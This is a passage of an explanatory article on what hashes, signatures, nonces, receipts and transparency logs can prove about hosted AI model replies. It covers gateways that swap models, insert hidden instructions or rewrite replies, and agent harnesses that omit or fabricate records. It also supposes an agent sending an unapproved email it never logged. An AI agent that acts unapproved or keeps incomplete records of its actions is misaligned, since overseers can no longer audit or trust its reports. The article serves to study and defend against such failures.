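# What cryptographic and execution evidence can establish about AI model outputs

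## The five claims and the tools that support them

Most people who use a large AI model send text over the internet to a *provider*, the party that runs the model, and get text back. They can't see what happens in between. Cryptography and special hardware offer ways to check some of it. Each method supports a particular claim about the reply, and people easily mistake evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

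Take a pharmacist who has to set a drug dose for a man of 60 who weighs 72 kg and has a serum creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. The right dose of many drugs depends on how fast they remove it, a rate that doctors call the creatinine clearance. The pharmacist types the figures into a hosted model, asks for the clearance, and gets the reply "67 mL/min". Someone could claim five different things about that reply:

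1. It answers the request that the pharmacist sent, and not an altered, older or different one. This is *request identity*.
2. It is the same, byte for byte, as a reference version that someone fixed earlier, such as the text that left the provider's server. This is *content integrity*.
3. A named party, say the provider, vouched for it. This is *publisher authentication*.
4. A stated model or program produced it. Evidence for this claim is *execution evidence*.
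5. It is right. This is *correctness*, and it needs a *specification*: a statement, fixed independently of the output, of what would count as a right output.

Here the specification might be the Cockcroft–Gault formula, a standard way to estimate creatinine clearance, applied to the man's actual weight and rounded to a whole number. Under that specification, 67 is correct. Other formulas for kidney function give different numbers, so whether an answer is correct depends on which formula is chosen.

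The patient's safety depends on correctness. The other claims matter partly as clues to correctness and partly because people ask who did what after something goes wrong. Chueayen (2026), in *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions*, observes that the party being questioned is then often the one that produced the record.

### From question to answer

The pharmacist's software first puts the question in a request, which is structured text containing the name of a model, the messages, any tools the model may use and some settings. If the software drops a digit at this point, no later evidence will reveal the error, because all of it will refer to the request as sent.

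The request often goes next to a *gateway*, a party between user and provider that forwards requests and outputs and may rewrite them. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the gateway checks the caller's credential, picks a provider account from a pool it manages, attaches that account's credential, forwards the request, returns the reply and records the usage. Encryption doesn't keep the gateway out, because the standard protocol, Transport Layer Security (TLS), protects each connection separately. The gateway sits where one connection ends and the next begins, so it sees the plain text. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the gateway can therefore change the instructions, choose another model or edit the reply. Request identity can fail if the gateway changes the instructions or the model, and content integrity can fail if it edits the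 reply. Publisher authentication can fail too, since the gateway controls whatever name appears on the reply.

Wu and colleagues also tested 20 such gateways against the official services for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. For identical requests, five gateways reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than the official service did. The pharmacist's question would come to a few dozen tokens. Those gateways either added a lot of hidden text or counted tokens in an unusual way, and outsiders can't tell which. Four gateways returned calls to tools that the request had switched off, though none did so when the researchers repeated the test. The team also screened 3,332 replies for harmful insertions and confirmed none.

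A gateway may also reply without calling the model. Microsoft offers a gateway feature called semantic caching, which stores replies and returns them for later prompts that are "similar in meaning, even if the text isn't identical".

If the request does reach the provider or an application built on the model, that service usually adds a *system prompt*, a block of instructions that the user doesn't see. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* shows that these instructions can affect the quality of replies. On April 16, 2026, the company added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, that limited the length of replies. Further testing linked the line to a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed it on April 20. In the preceding weeks, a lowered default for reasoning effort and a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning had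 also made replies worse. Anthropic found that its underlying model service was unaffected throughout, so evidence that the right model was running would have shown no problem even though users had good reason to complain.

The model then processes the combined text using its *weights*, the billions of numbers set in training that distinguish one model from another. The claim about execution can fail here, because a cheaper model costs less to run and the customer may not notice the swap. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a test meant to identify a model from its answers, and another three deviated substantially from the official models. Wu and colleagues found behavioral differences at seven of ten cheap gateways and at two of ten that charged the official price or more. The difference between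 the price groups is suggestive but, with a p-value of 0.07, falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When they retested 35 pairings of gateway and model 11 to 18 days later, the result had changed for seven. Altered instructions or settings can cause the same differences as a swapped model, so these tests can show that something differs but not which model ran.

A model's weights produce a probability for every possible next token. The provider's software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same request to the same weights can therefore return 67 today and something else tomorrow, so a different answer is poor evidence that the model has changed.

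Finally, the provider sends the reply back, often as a *stream* of small pieces sent as the model produces them. Anyone who handles the pieces can drop, reorder or alter them. If the full reply was "67 mL/min, provided his creatinine is stable" and the stream breaks off after "mL/min", everything the user receives is genuine, but the condition is missing.

### Hashes, signatures, commitments and nonces

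A *hash function* turns a string of bytes of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the *digest*. SHA-256, the most common choice, gives a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same digest, while a trivial change, such as "67 ml/min" for "67 mL/min", gives a digest with no visible relation to the original one. There are more possible inputs than digests, so some inputs must share a digest. *Collision resistance* is the assumption that nobody can find two such inputs. For SHA-256, a brute-force search would take about $2^{128}$ attempts. If the assumption holds, matching digests mean matching texts. But a hash involves no secret, so anyone can compute the digest of any text, including a forgery.

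A *digital signature* uses a linked pair of keys. The *issuer*, the party that signs, generates both, keeps the private key secret and gives out the public one. The issuer signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message. If the check passes, somebody with the private key signed exactly this message, provided that nobody can forge signatures without the key and that the key hasn't leaked. To attribute the signature to a named company, the checker also has to know whose key it is, which the mathematics can't establish. Chueayen, who proposes a format for signed records of AI decisions, warns that a public key included in such a record shows that the record is intact but not who issued it. A forger can include a key too. The checker therefore has to get the key by some other route, and at some point has to accept something without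 further evidence, which is called a *trust anchor*.

Even a signature made with the right key doesn't show where the content came from. In an example from *Witnessd* (2026), Alice signs a document that a language model may have written for her, and the signature is valid.

Findings in 2026 gave reason to doubt the assumption that nobody can forge a signature. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate signature scheme that no production system relied on. On December 2, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and two other government bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography now in use but posed no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI described the problem as weaknesses in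 the underlying mathematics. They named no algorithm, but said that the US government's post-quantum standards, which aim to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. Chueayen's format uses Ed25519, a popular signature scheme that is not among those standards and that a large enough quantum computer could break. It isn't public whether the new findings affect Ed25519. Someone who needs a signature to still be reliable in ten years has reason to want a newer scheme.

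A *commitment* fixes a value now and leaves its disclosure for later. To commit to a message $m$, a party picks a long random string $r$ and publishes

$$C = H(r \,\|\, m),$$

where $H$ is a hash function and $\|$ joins the two strings. Later the party reveals $r$ and $m$, and anyone can recompute $C$. Collision resistance makes the commitment *binding*: the party can't produce a different message that fits. The random string makes it *hiding*, so that $C$ gives away nothing useful about $m$ in the meantime.

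Without $r$, an attacker can recover a guessable message from its hash, and the pharmacist's question is easy to guess. Whole-year ages from 18 to 100, whole kilograms from 40 to 150, creatinine from 0.4 to 10.0 in steps of 0.1, and two sexes make about 1.8 million combinations. An attacker who knows the wording can hash them all on a laptop in seconds and see which one matches. Chueayen's records have this weakness because they carry a plain hash of the request, which is why the specification includes an instruction to treat the hash as potentially personal data. Providers can also commit to weights. A *model commitment* is a short published value that binds a provider to one exact set of weights without revealing them.

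A *nonce* is a number used only once. The pharmacist's software picks a long random one, sends it with the request and accepts only a signed reply that includes it. A reply signed yesterday can't include it, so the signature must be newer than the request. This works if nobody can predict the number and the software never reuses one. A signed timestamp is weaker evidence, because the issuer chooses what time to put in it.

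Combining these produces a *receipt*, a signed statement about one model call. The issuer hashes the request with its nonce, hashes the reply, and signs the two digests as a pair. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) develops such a scheme for existing services. It calls the signed object an "attestation", which is easily confused with *remote attestation*, a statement signed by hardware about the software loaded on a machine. Remote attestation usually comes from a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from the machine's operator.

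Cryptographers call the party that produces evidence the *prover* and the party that checks it, or its software, the *verifier*. The verifier doesn't have to trust the prover. It follows a fixed procedure, and a good procedure accepts an honest prover's evidence for a true statement (*completeness*) and almost never accepts evidence for a false one (*soundness*). With a receipt, the prover is the issuer and the statement is roughly "I signed this pair". With a *proof of inference*, the prover is the provider, and it proves cryptographically the far stronger statement that an output follows from a request and a committed model. Neither kind of evidence establishes that 67 is the right number.

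### One claim without the others

Suppose the model wrongly answers "76 mL/min", and the provider signs a receipt for the request, the nonce and that reply. The receipt passes every check, and the man gets a dose meant for someone with better kidney function. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a verifier that looks up the signer in a trusted registry, checks the signature and its expiry date, rehashes the exact bytes of the output and rejects used nonces. The paper states that these checks establish the output's integrity and origin, but not whether its content is safe.

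If "67 mL/min" turns up on an unsigned scrap of paper, the pharmacist has no evidence for the other four claims but can still confirm the number with a calculator in under a minute. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, similarly notes that people who are sent the code for the HAWK attack can see for themselves that it recovers keys. A subtler result in the same batch, a faster attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher, is harder to check. A machine-checkable proof can help, but an expert may still have to confirm that the theorem means what people think it does. An anonymous answer is good enough when the specification is clear and the check is easy, but often these conditions aren't met.

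A semantic cache can return an unaltered answer to a different question. Suppose a colleague has just asked about a man of 80 with the same weight and creatinine, whose clearance is 50 mL/min. That question differs from the pharmacist's by one digit. The cache compares prompts by meaning and applies a threshold set by the gateway's operator, so it may treat the two questions as the same. Microsoft's sample configuration keeps replies for 60 seconds and shares them only within one subscription, so a mismatched reply would most likely come from a colleague's recent question. The pharmacist then reads "50 mL/min", which the right model wrote and nobody changed, but which is the answer for the man of 80 rather than for the pharmacist's patient.

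The right model can also give a wrong answer. Suppose the provider runs the promised weights on the exact request and can prove it, but the reply is "57 mL/min", which is the figure for a woman with the same measurements. The proof is still valid, because it shows only that the provider followed a procedure for producing likely text. Conversely, a cheaper substitute model may well give the correct answer, 67, in which case someone has cheated the pharmacist without harming the patient.

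| Claim | Typical evidence | Main assumptions | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request identity | Receipt covering a hash of the request and a fresh nonce | The verifier trusts the right issuer; the nonce is new and unpredictable | Which hidden instructions joined the request; which model ran |
| Content integrity | Digest that matches a reference digest | The reference is authentic; nobody can find collisions | Who produced the content; whether the reference version was any good |
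| Publisher authentication | Digital signature | The private key is secret; the public key belongs to the named party; nobody can forge signatures | How the signer came by the output |
| Execution (a stated model produced the output) | Remote attestation, proof of inference, or running the model again | Respectively: the hardware isolation holds; the proof system is sound; the verifier has the same weights and settings | Whether the reply is true |
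| Correctness | Direct check against a specification | The specification captures what the user needs; the check is reliable | Where the output came from |

Some of the claims depend on others. The hash is the clearest example. If the provider sends a digest with the reply and both pass through a dishonest gateway, the gateway can change the reply and replace the digest with one that matches. Comparing the reply with the digest can then detect transmission errors but not the attack. The comparison can detect tampering only if the digest is signed or arrives by a route the attacker can't alter. A request hash in an unsigned reply doesn't protect against such a gateway either, because the gateway has the request and can compute the hash itself.

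A valid signature on a reply provides some content integrity, because it shows that nobody has changed the reply since it was signed. It doesn't rule out earlier changes. A gateway can rewrite a reply and then truthfully sign that it returned the rewritten version. Guan notes that if the verifier trusts the wrong issuer, the signed statement proves only that this issuer signed it.

Execution evidence has to cover the particular request and output. Proof that the promised model ran on some question doesn't help the pharmacist, and remote attestation alone describes the software on a machine, not the pharmacist's exchange with it.

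Evidence of execution can also give some support for correctness if the model has a track record. If a model answered 990 of a thousand questions like the pharmacist's correctly in a test, then evidence that it produced the reply is a decent reason to believe the answer of 67. But that confidence comes from the test, and it carries over only if the model still runs with the same system prompt and settings. These changed three times in seven weeks in Claude Code.

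## Request identity: which request the output answers

Request identity ties an output to one particular request, but people use the word "request" for four different things:

1. The *request ID*, a label that the provider or gateway assigns to a call.
2. The bytes that the user's software sent.
3. The meaning of those bytes, that is, the data a program gets by reading them. Two requests can differ in spacing and still contain the same data.
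4. The *effective request*, which is what the model processes after the gateway has rewritten the request and the provider has filled in default settings and added its system prompt.

A request ID only locates an entry in somebody's log, so it isn't evidence of what the request contained. Phala's *Receipt* describes a gateway that Phala runs inside a TEE, where each reply comes with an ID. The client uses the ID to fetch a signed receipt containing hashes of the request and the reply, then compares them with hashes of its own copies. If the log disappears, the ID is useless. NanoGPT, which resells access to models, found in its own tests that receipts at RedPill, the service behind it, were gone within a day. A pharmacist who expects questions later should save the receipt and the full request, because the ID may no longer retrieve the receipt.

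### When two requests count as the same

Most model services accept requests in JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. JSON allows the same value to be written in several ways, so a client can write the temperature setting, which controls how random the output is, as 1, 1.0 or 1e0. A gateway that reads the request and writes it out again may change how values are written, the spacing or the order of the fields. The request still has the same meaning, but a hash of its bytes changes completely.

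Phala hashes the exact bytes of the request, so the client has to keep an exact copy of what it sent. This is strict and simple, but brittle, because even an extra newline changes the hash. Phala's older *Confidential AI API* gives the hash of a sample request and notes that the sample doesn't end with a newline.

The alternative is *canonicalisation*, converting the data to one agreed spelling before hashing it. AEX, Guan's receipt scheme, uses the rules in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman. The software removes spaces between elements, sorts fields by name and writes every number in a fixed way, so 4.50 becomes 4.5 and all three spellings of the temperature become 1. It keeps the order of lists, since the order of messages in a conversation matters, and rejects requests that use the same field name twice.

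These rules apply to the structure of the request and leave the text inside it alone. The pharmacist's figures are part of a sentence, so "1.2 mg/dL", "1.20 mg/dL" and the equivalent "106 µmol/L" all give different hashes. Unicode has two characters that look like µ, and Rundgren and colleagues deliberately don't merge such lookalikes, so swapping one for the other also changes the hash. The scheme stores values sent as numbers with limited precision, so two very long integers that differ only in the last digit can round to the same value and give the same hash. Rundgren and colleagues recommend sending long integers as text.

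Canonicalisation matters in practice because honest gateways rewrite JSON. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes signatures designed for traffic that passes through a gateway. It reports that signing the full message would cause honest traffic to be rejected, while signing a canonical form of the important fields caused no false rejections in the paper's tests.

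The signed text can also leave out too much of the request. According to *Verify Signature*, EigenCloud signs the network identifier, the model's name, the text of all the messages and the output, joined without separators. The signed text doesn't record where each message ends or who wrote it, so moving a sentence from the system prompt to the user's message can leave the signed text unchanged. The signature doesn't cover the temperature either.

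### The request commitment in AEX

Guan designed AEX so that existing JSON services could issue receipts without changing anything else. The client adds one field to its request to ask for a receipt, and the service adds one field to its reply. The request half of the receipt is a hash, in outline

$$C = \text{SHA-256}\big(\text{tag} \,\|\, \text{JCS}(B,\, R_B,\, N)\big).$$

Here $R_B$ stands for the parts of the request the client wants to protect, and $B$, the *binding descriptor*, records which parts those are. $N$ is an optional nonce chosen by the client. JCS puts all three into canonical form. The tag is the fixed string AEX-REQ-V1, which prevents anyone from passing off the hash of another kind of object as the hash of a request.

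The issuer computes $C$ from the request it received, and the pharmacist's software computes $C$ from the request it sent. If the results differ, something changed in transit. Because the hash includes $B$, a gateway can't switch to a weaker descriptor without detection.

The client has three ways to choose what to protect:

- *Full* covers the whole request. Even a harmless tracking number added by the gateway causes a mismatch.
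- *Exclude* covers everything except the top-level fields that the client lists, such as that tracking number.
- *Include* covers only the top-level fields that the client lists.

In the third mode, the hash also covers a list of the protected fields that were absent from the request. Suppose the pharmacist's software lists the model, messages and tools as protected fields but sends no tools. If the hash covered only the fields that were present, a gateway could add a web search tool without changing the hash. Because the hash also covers the absence of the tools field, adding it causes a mismatch.

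The rule protects only the fields the client lists. Some services put the system prompt in a top-level field, separate from the messages. If the client lists only the model and the messages, a gateway can add a system prompt without changing the commitment. Full or exclude is safer for anyone who doesn't know every field the service accepts.

Some changes to a request are legitimate, such as when a hospital's gateway replaces a setting's outdated name with the current one. AEX therefore allows a second hash, the *effective-request commitment*, computed over the changed request with the same descriptor and nonce. Each trusted party that changed the request signs a *request-transform receipt*, which names that party and gives the hashes before and after the change. The first receipt must start from the client's commitment, each later receipt must start from the previous receipt's final hash,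 and the last must end at the effective-request commitment.

A verifier who checks this chain learns who took responsibility for the changes but not what they were, because a hash doesn't reveal the new text. The pharmacist has to obtain the rewritten request and hash it, or trust the party that rewrote it. Both commitments use the same descriptor, so a change to an unprotected field doesn't appear in either.

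AEX is still a prototype. Guan tested it on one machine with a simulated provider, where checking an ordinary reply took a median of about 0.5 milliseconds and checking one with two request-transform receipts took about 1 millisecond. This is fast enough to be practical, but providers would have to agree to sign. Phala's gateway already does something similar. Phala's *Receipts and Sessions* describes receipts that contain one hash of the request as it arrived and another of the request the gateway sent on.

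Whether a receipt reveals that an answer belongs to a different request depends on who signs it. The semantic cache gave the pharmacist "50 mL/min", the answer to a colleague's question about the man of 80. If the provider signed that reply, the receipt covers the colleague's question, and the pharmacist's software finds a mismatch. If the gateway signs its own receipts, it can pair the pharmacist's question with the cached answer, and every check passes.

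### Replay and time

Suppose the pharmacist asks in March whether any batch of a drug is under recall, and asks again in June in the same words. Without a nonce, both requests have the same commitment, so a gateway can return the signed March reply in June and the receipt will verify. A fresh nonce in the June request prevents this because the March receipt can't contain it.

Anyone who wants to know that a receipt is fresh has to supply the nonce. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, a proposed format for receipts from software inside a TEE, requires this and asks for at least 64 bits of randomness. If the issuer picks the nonce, it could have done so months ago. A nonce is also weak evidence for an auditor who arrives a year later, because the auditor didn't choose it and can't tell when someone else did.

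A verifier without a nonce can record the receipts it receives and reject duplicates. This stops a gateway from using a receipt twice with the same verifier, but not from presenting an old receipt that the verifier has never received.

Even a good nonce dates only the signature, so a provider that keeps its own cache can take an answer from March, add the June nonce and sign the pair. The nonce also doesn't stop a gateway from sending the same request twenty times and choosing which reply to forward. Since model outputs are partly random, the replies will differ, and each will have a valid receipt for the pharmacist's exact request. The provider could prevent this repeated sending by refusing any nonce it has already received.

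Most receipts also carry a timestamp, which is only as reliable as the issuer that wrote it. Secure hardware doesn't necessarily fix this. Tsyrulnikov notes that software inside AWS Nitro, Amazon's isolated environment, gets the time from the host machine it's supposed to be isolated from.

*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001) describes an outside time-stamping authority that signs a statement that some data existed before a given time. If the pharmacist sends it a hash of the receipt in June, nobody can later argue that the provider made up the receipt in September. The timestamp sets only a latest date for the receipt, which could have been years old in June. An auditor can establish an earliest date only if the request includes something that nobody could have known before that date, such as that day's value from a public source of random numbers.

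A provider can also register its receipts in a public append-only log, so that it can't later swap one for another. The RFC Editor published a standard for such logs in June 2026, aimed mainly at software supply chains. It requires the log to keep entries in order, never delete or change them, and show everyone the same sequence. According to the standard, this doesn't prevent dishonest issuers but "holds them accountable". The log can't reveal a receipt that the provider never submitted, but users can refuse receipts that come without proof of being in the log.

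### Recovering a guessable request

Putting request hashes in a public log lets anyone try to recover the requests by hashing guesses. The pharmacist's question is easy to recover this way because it has only about 1.8 million plausible versions, and the rest of the request usually has the same wording and settings each time.

Guan recommends long random nonces partly for this reason, but the sample receipts in AEX include the nonce unencrypted. Anyone who has such a receipt and a laptop can still test guesses at the patient's question by adding the nonce to each guess before hashing it. A visible nonce does prevent an attacker from using one precomputed table of hashes on every receipt, and it gives two receipts for the same question different hashes.

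The random value, or nonce, has to stay secret to prevent guessing. With a secret 128-bit nonce in the hash, an attacker would have to guess the nonce as well as the patient's details, and there are $2^{128}$ possible nonces. Tsyrulnikov points out that an auditor who has only the request can no longer recompute the hash, so somebody has to give the auditor the nonce too.

A provider could instead use one secret key for all its hashes, an option that Chueayen mentions. A single key is easier to manage, but an auditor who is given it to check one request can also test guesses about every other request. With a separate secret for each request, the pharmacist can reveal one and keep the rest private.

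The reply needs the same protection. Someone with a plain hash of "67 mL/min" could guess the reply even more easily than the question, and would then know the patient's kidney function.

### Hidden prompts and added instructions

AEX explicitly states that it doesn't prove the absence of a hidden prompt. The provider hashes the request as it arrives and can add any text afterwards. If it adds a line limiting the length of replies, as Anthropic briefly did in Claude Code, the commitment to the pharmacist's request doesn't change. Protecting absent fields doesn't help, because the field was absent when the request arrived.

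The effective-request commitment also doesn't show that the model received no other input. It is optional, and Guan defines it as covering the "publicly explainable" request, which leaves room for private instructions. More fundamentally, a receipt can't rule out other input because its signature covers only what the signer chose to include. That would take evidence covering everything that went into the computation, which some cryptographic proofs of inference can provide for a hidden prompt that the provider has committed to in advance.

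A more modest measure would be to include a separate hash of the system prompt in every receipt, which Tsyrulnikov lists as a possible addition to AIR. Customers could then notice that the prompt had changed without seeing it, though they would have to trust the provider that the hash belongs to the prompt in use. The hash would have to exclude any part of the prompt that changes routinely, such as today's date.

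An instruction that a gateway adds is easier to detect. Suppose the gateway inserts "Reply with a number only", so the pharmacist never learns that the estimate assumes stable creatinine. If the provider signs a commitment to the full request it received, that commitment won't match the pharmacist's. The gateway can't fix the mismatch by also sending the original request and using its receipt, because that receipt covers a different reply. Luo and colleagues also have a program on the user's machine sign the outgoing request, which lets the provider detect the change before the model runs. Both methods need the provider's cooperation, without which the pharmacist has to rely on the gateway to report its own changes.

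### Conversations and retrieved documents

Suppose the pharmacist follows up with "And if his creatinine rises to 1.8?" The answer is 44 mL/min for the man of 60 and 33 for the man of 80, and the new message alone doesn't show which man is meant. In many services the client resends the whole conversation with every message, so a hash of the messages also covers the earlier turns. If a gateway changes the age in the first turn, the hash for the second turn won't match.

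Other services store the conversation and let the client send only the new message and the ID of the previous reply. The hash then covers that ID instead of the patient's details, so the pharmacist again depends on somebody's log. Each receipt could include a hash of the one before it, which Chueayen's format allows and Tsyrulnikov suggests for a later version of AIR. This would show the order of the turns, but not whether the provider dropped an early turn to save space before running the model.

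An *agent*, a program in which the model can call tools and act on the results, makes "the request" harder to identify. The pharmacist types one sentence, but the agent searches the hospital's files, finds a dosing guideline and sends the model a request that consists mostly of the guideline. A commitment to that request covers every word, so the receipt is just as valid if the search returned last year's guideline. Phala accordingly treats agent tools and browser automation as separate trust boundaries, which its receipts don't cover.

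The receipt can still help an investigation if the hospital kept the full request, because the hospital can then show which version of the guideline it sent. If it kept only the pharmacist's sentence and runs the search again, it may get a different document and a hash that doesn't match the one in the receipt. If the provider does the searching, the documents, like a hidden prompt, never appear in the client's request.

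A single hash is also hard to audit because checking it requires the whole request, including the patient notes. Tsyrulnikov also proposes separate hashes for the question, the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the tool results, which would let an outside reviewer check the guideline without seeing the patient's file.

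## Content integrity: whether the output has been changed

A content integrity check compares an output with an earlier reference version, so it can detect only changes made after that reference was fixed. The provider can fix the reference when the model finishes, after a safety filter has run, or as the reply leaves its servers. A gateway can fix one after making its own edits. If the model writes "67 mL/min, provided his creatinine is stable" and the provider hashes the text after its filter has deleted the condition, every later check on "67 mL/min" will pass.

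Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Hearsay* with an agent's *harness*, the program that calls tools on the model's behalf and writes the record of the run. They added a hash chain to the records of a harness called aider, then made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. All 28 records passed the hash check because nobody had altered them after the harness wrote them.

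### Streamed replies

AEX, Guan's receipt scheme, links the pieces of a streamed reply in a chain. If the provider instead sent one signed hash at the end, a connection that broke early would leave the user unable to check the text already received. Signing each piece separately would let a gateway drop one piece or swap two, because the remaining signatures would still verify.

The chain starts from the request. If $r$ is the request commitment and $e$ is the effective-request commitment (or $r$ again, if there isn't one), then

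$$\text{chain}_0 = \text{SHA-256}(\text{tag}_1 \,\|\, r \,\|\, e).$$

For each numbered chunk $C_i$, in canonical form, the issuer computes

$$H_i = \text{SHA-256}(\text{tag}_2 \,\|\, i \,\|\, C_i), \qquad \text{chain}_i = \text{SHA-256}(\text{chain}_{i-1} \,\|\, H_i),$$

and it signs the value that it reaches after the last chunk. The tags serve the same purpose as the tag in the request commitment.

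Suppose the reply to the pharmacist arrives in three chunks: "67 mL/min", then ", provided his creatinine", then " is stable". The provider signs $\text{chain}_3$. The pharmacist's software computes $\text{chain}_0$ from its own copy of the request and adds each chunk to the chain as it arrives.

If a gateway deletes the second chunk, the pharmacist reads "67 mL/min is stable", which is fluent but has a different meaning. The software counts " is stable" as chunk 2, so its final value doesn't match the signed one. If the gateway swaps the last two chunks, the final values also differ, because each step hashes the result of the previous step and each $H_i$ includes the chunk's number. If the stream stops after the first chunk, the software has the right value for $\text{chain}_1$ but no signature on it. The gateway can't sign that value without the provider's key, and the signature on $\text{chain}_3$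 isn't valid for $\text{chain}_1$.

The provider can also sign intermediate values, which Guan calls checkpoints. If the stream breaks off, the software can then tell whether the beginning of the reply was verified. But a verified beginning isn't necessarily safe to use. A checkpoint after the first chunk would confirm "67 mL/min" without its condition, so software that calculates doses should wait for the final signature. The cryptography adds little to the wait. In Guan's local tests, verifying a stream with checkpoints took a median of 0.8 milliseconds.

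The chain's final value depends on how the text is divided into chunks. A gateway that merges two chunks changes that value even if the text stays the same, and AEX counts this as rewriting the output.

### Rewritten outputs

A hospital's gateway may rewrite a reply to redact a patient's name, filter unsafe content or collect a stream into a single message. AEX allows this if each party that makes a change signs for it. The provider signs an *origin-output receipt* for the complete original. Each trusted party that changes the output then signs an *output-transform receipt*, which contains the output's hashes before and after the change, the form of each version (stream or single object) and a policy label such as "buffer-and-collapse/v1". As with requests, the receipts must form a chain, in this case from the provider's original to the version the pharmacist received.

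This proves the lineage of a complete output, but not that a piece of text is the beginning of the provider's stream. Suppose the gateway moves the condition to the front: "If his creatinine is stable, 67 mL/min". The first chunk the pharmacist receives is no longer the first chunk the provider signed, so the provider's checkpoints don't apply to it. AEX therefore forbids checkpoints on rewritten outputs, and the software must treat the whole text as unverified until the last receipt arrives.

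Guan states that a valid lineage doesn't show that a change is correct, reasonable or minimal. If the gateway's policy is to delete everything after the unit, the receipts will still verify, even though the pharmacist doesn't see the condition. But the receipts do show that somebody rewrote the reply, and if the pharmacist asks for the original, its hash shows whether the provider has handed over the right text.

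Someone can also use the hash of the original reply to recover redacted text by guessing, as with requests. If the gateway removed only a surname, someone who knows the rest of the original reply can try common surnames until one produces the same hash, unless the original included a secret random value.

### Missing records

Suppose the hospital gives an investigator 40 receipts, each containing a hash of the one before. If someone has removed receipt 17, the investigator can detect the gap because the hash in receipt 18 doesn't match receipt 16. A patient who has only receipt 18 can't make that comparison, so Chueayen claims only that chained receipts make tampering evident to a party that follows the whole sequence.

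A chain of receipts can pass verification and still be incomplete. Removing the last few receipts breaks no links. An issuer can also drop a receipt from the middle, then rebuild and re-sign everything after it, and no one can detect the change unless someone else kept a copy of a later hash. A call that the issuer never recorded also leaves no gap in the chain.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that better signatures or hash chains can't solve this last problem. Take the claim that a person approved every email an agent sent in March. In one possible history, the agent sent two approved emails and logged both. In another, it also sent a third email without approval and didn't log it. The log, its signatures, its hash chain and any outsider's copy of its latest hash are identical in both cases. Someone who reads only this log has to reach the same verdict in both,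 and so can't safely confirm the claim. Refuting the claim takes only one email that certainly came from the agent and isn't on a complete list of approvals.

Confirming the claim requires a record that the agent's operator doesn't write. Dai and colleagues built one by logging all traffic between the harness and the model, the processes the harness started, and the files that changed. They then compared this ledger with the harness's record, counting anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the harness's record as a fabrication or an alteration. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 planted changes and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, had itself left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs.

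The ledger records only model traffic, so it doesn't contain a run's last tool output, which never goes back to the model. The ledger's operator could also rewrite it. Dai and colleagues checked for this by retrieving the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in that test, and the copies matched the ledger exactly. For disputes with the provider itself, the pharmacist's software can keep a second record by saving everything it sends and receives.

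### Public logs and Merkle trees

To stop a provider from swapping receipts later, the operator of a public append-only log needs cheap ways to prove that a record is in the log and that nobody has changed the older records. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify such a log for the certificates that identify websites. It uses a *Merkle tree*, in which each hash above the bottom row covers the two hashes below it. With seven receipts, the tree looks like this:

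```
                root
             /        \
        h1234          h567
       /     \        /    \
     h12     h34    h56     h7
    /  \    /  \   /  \
   h1  h2  h3  h4 h5  h6
```

Here h4 is the hash of receipt 4, h34 is the hash of h3 and h4 joined, and so on. The operator signs the root. Laurie and colleagues add one byte before hashing a record and a different byte before hashing a joined pair, so that no one can pass off h3 joined to h4 as a single record.

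An *inclusion proof* shows that a record is in the log. If the pharmacist has receipt 4, the operator supplies h3, h12 and h567. The software hashes the receipt to get h4, combines it with h3 to get h34, then with h12 to get h1234, and finally with h567. If the result equals the signed root, the log contains the receipt. Doubling the size of the log adds only about one hash to the proof. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design that needs 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events.

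A *consistency proof* shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one. When the log had four receipts, its root was h1234. Anyone who saved that root can ask for h567 and check that the two hashes combine into the current root. If the operator has since altered receipt 2, it cannot find a value for h567 that passes this check.

An operator can still keep two trees and show them to different people, with valid proofs for each. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues call this *equivocation* in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. Users can detect it by comparing the signed roots they have received. Two different signed roots for the same number of records are evidence against the operator. Laurie and colleagues don't specify how users should compare roots and therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

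A call that nobody submitted to the log still stays hidden. For certificates, the intended remedy is for browsers to reject any that are unlogged, which makes those certificates nearly useless. But a model's reply, such as "67 mL/min", is just as useful to its reader without a log entry, so refusing unlogged replies works only when the recipient wants a log. If a hospital promises to log every model call about a patient and an employee makes one without logging it, nobody involved has a reason to refuse the reply. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which proposes a tamper-evident log for agents, lists completeness as a non-goal.

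Merkle trees also make selective disclosure easy, because the operator can prove that one receipt is in the log without showing the others. This protects patients' privacy but also allows cherry-picking. An operator with 1,000 logged receipts could show an auditor only the 900 that look good, each with a valid proof. The auditor can guard against this by finding out how many records the signed root covers and choosing which positions to inspect.

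### Hard cases

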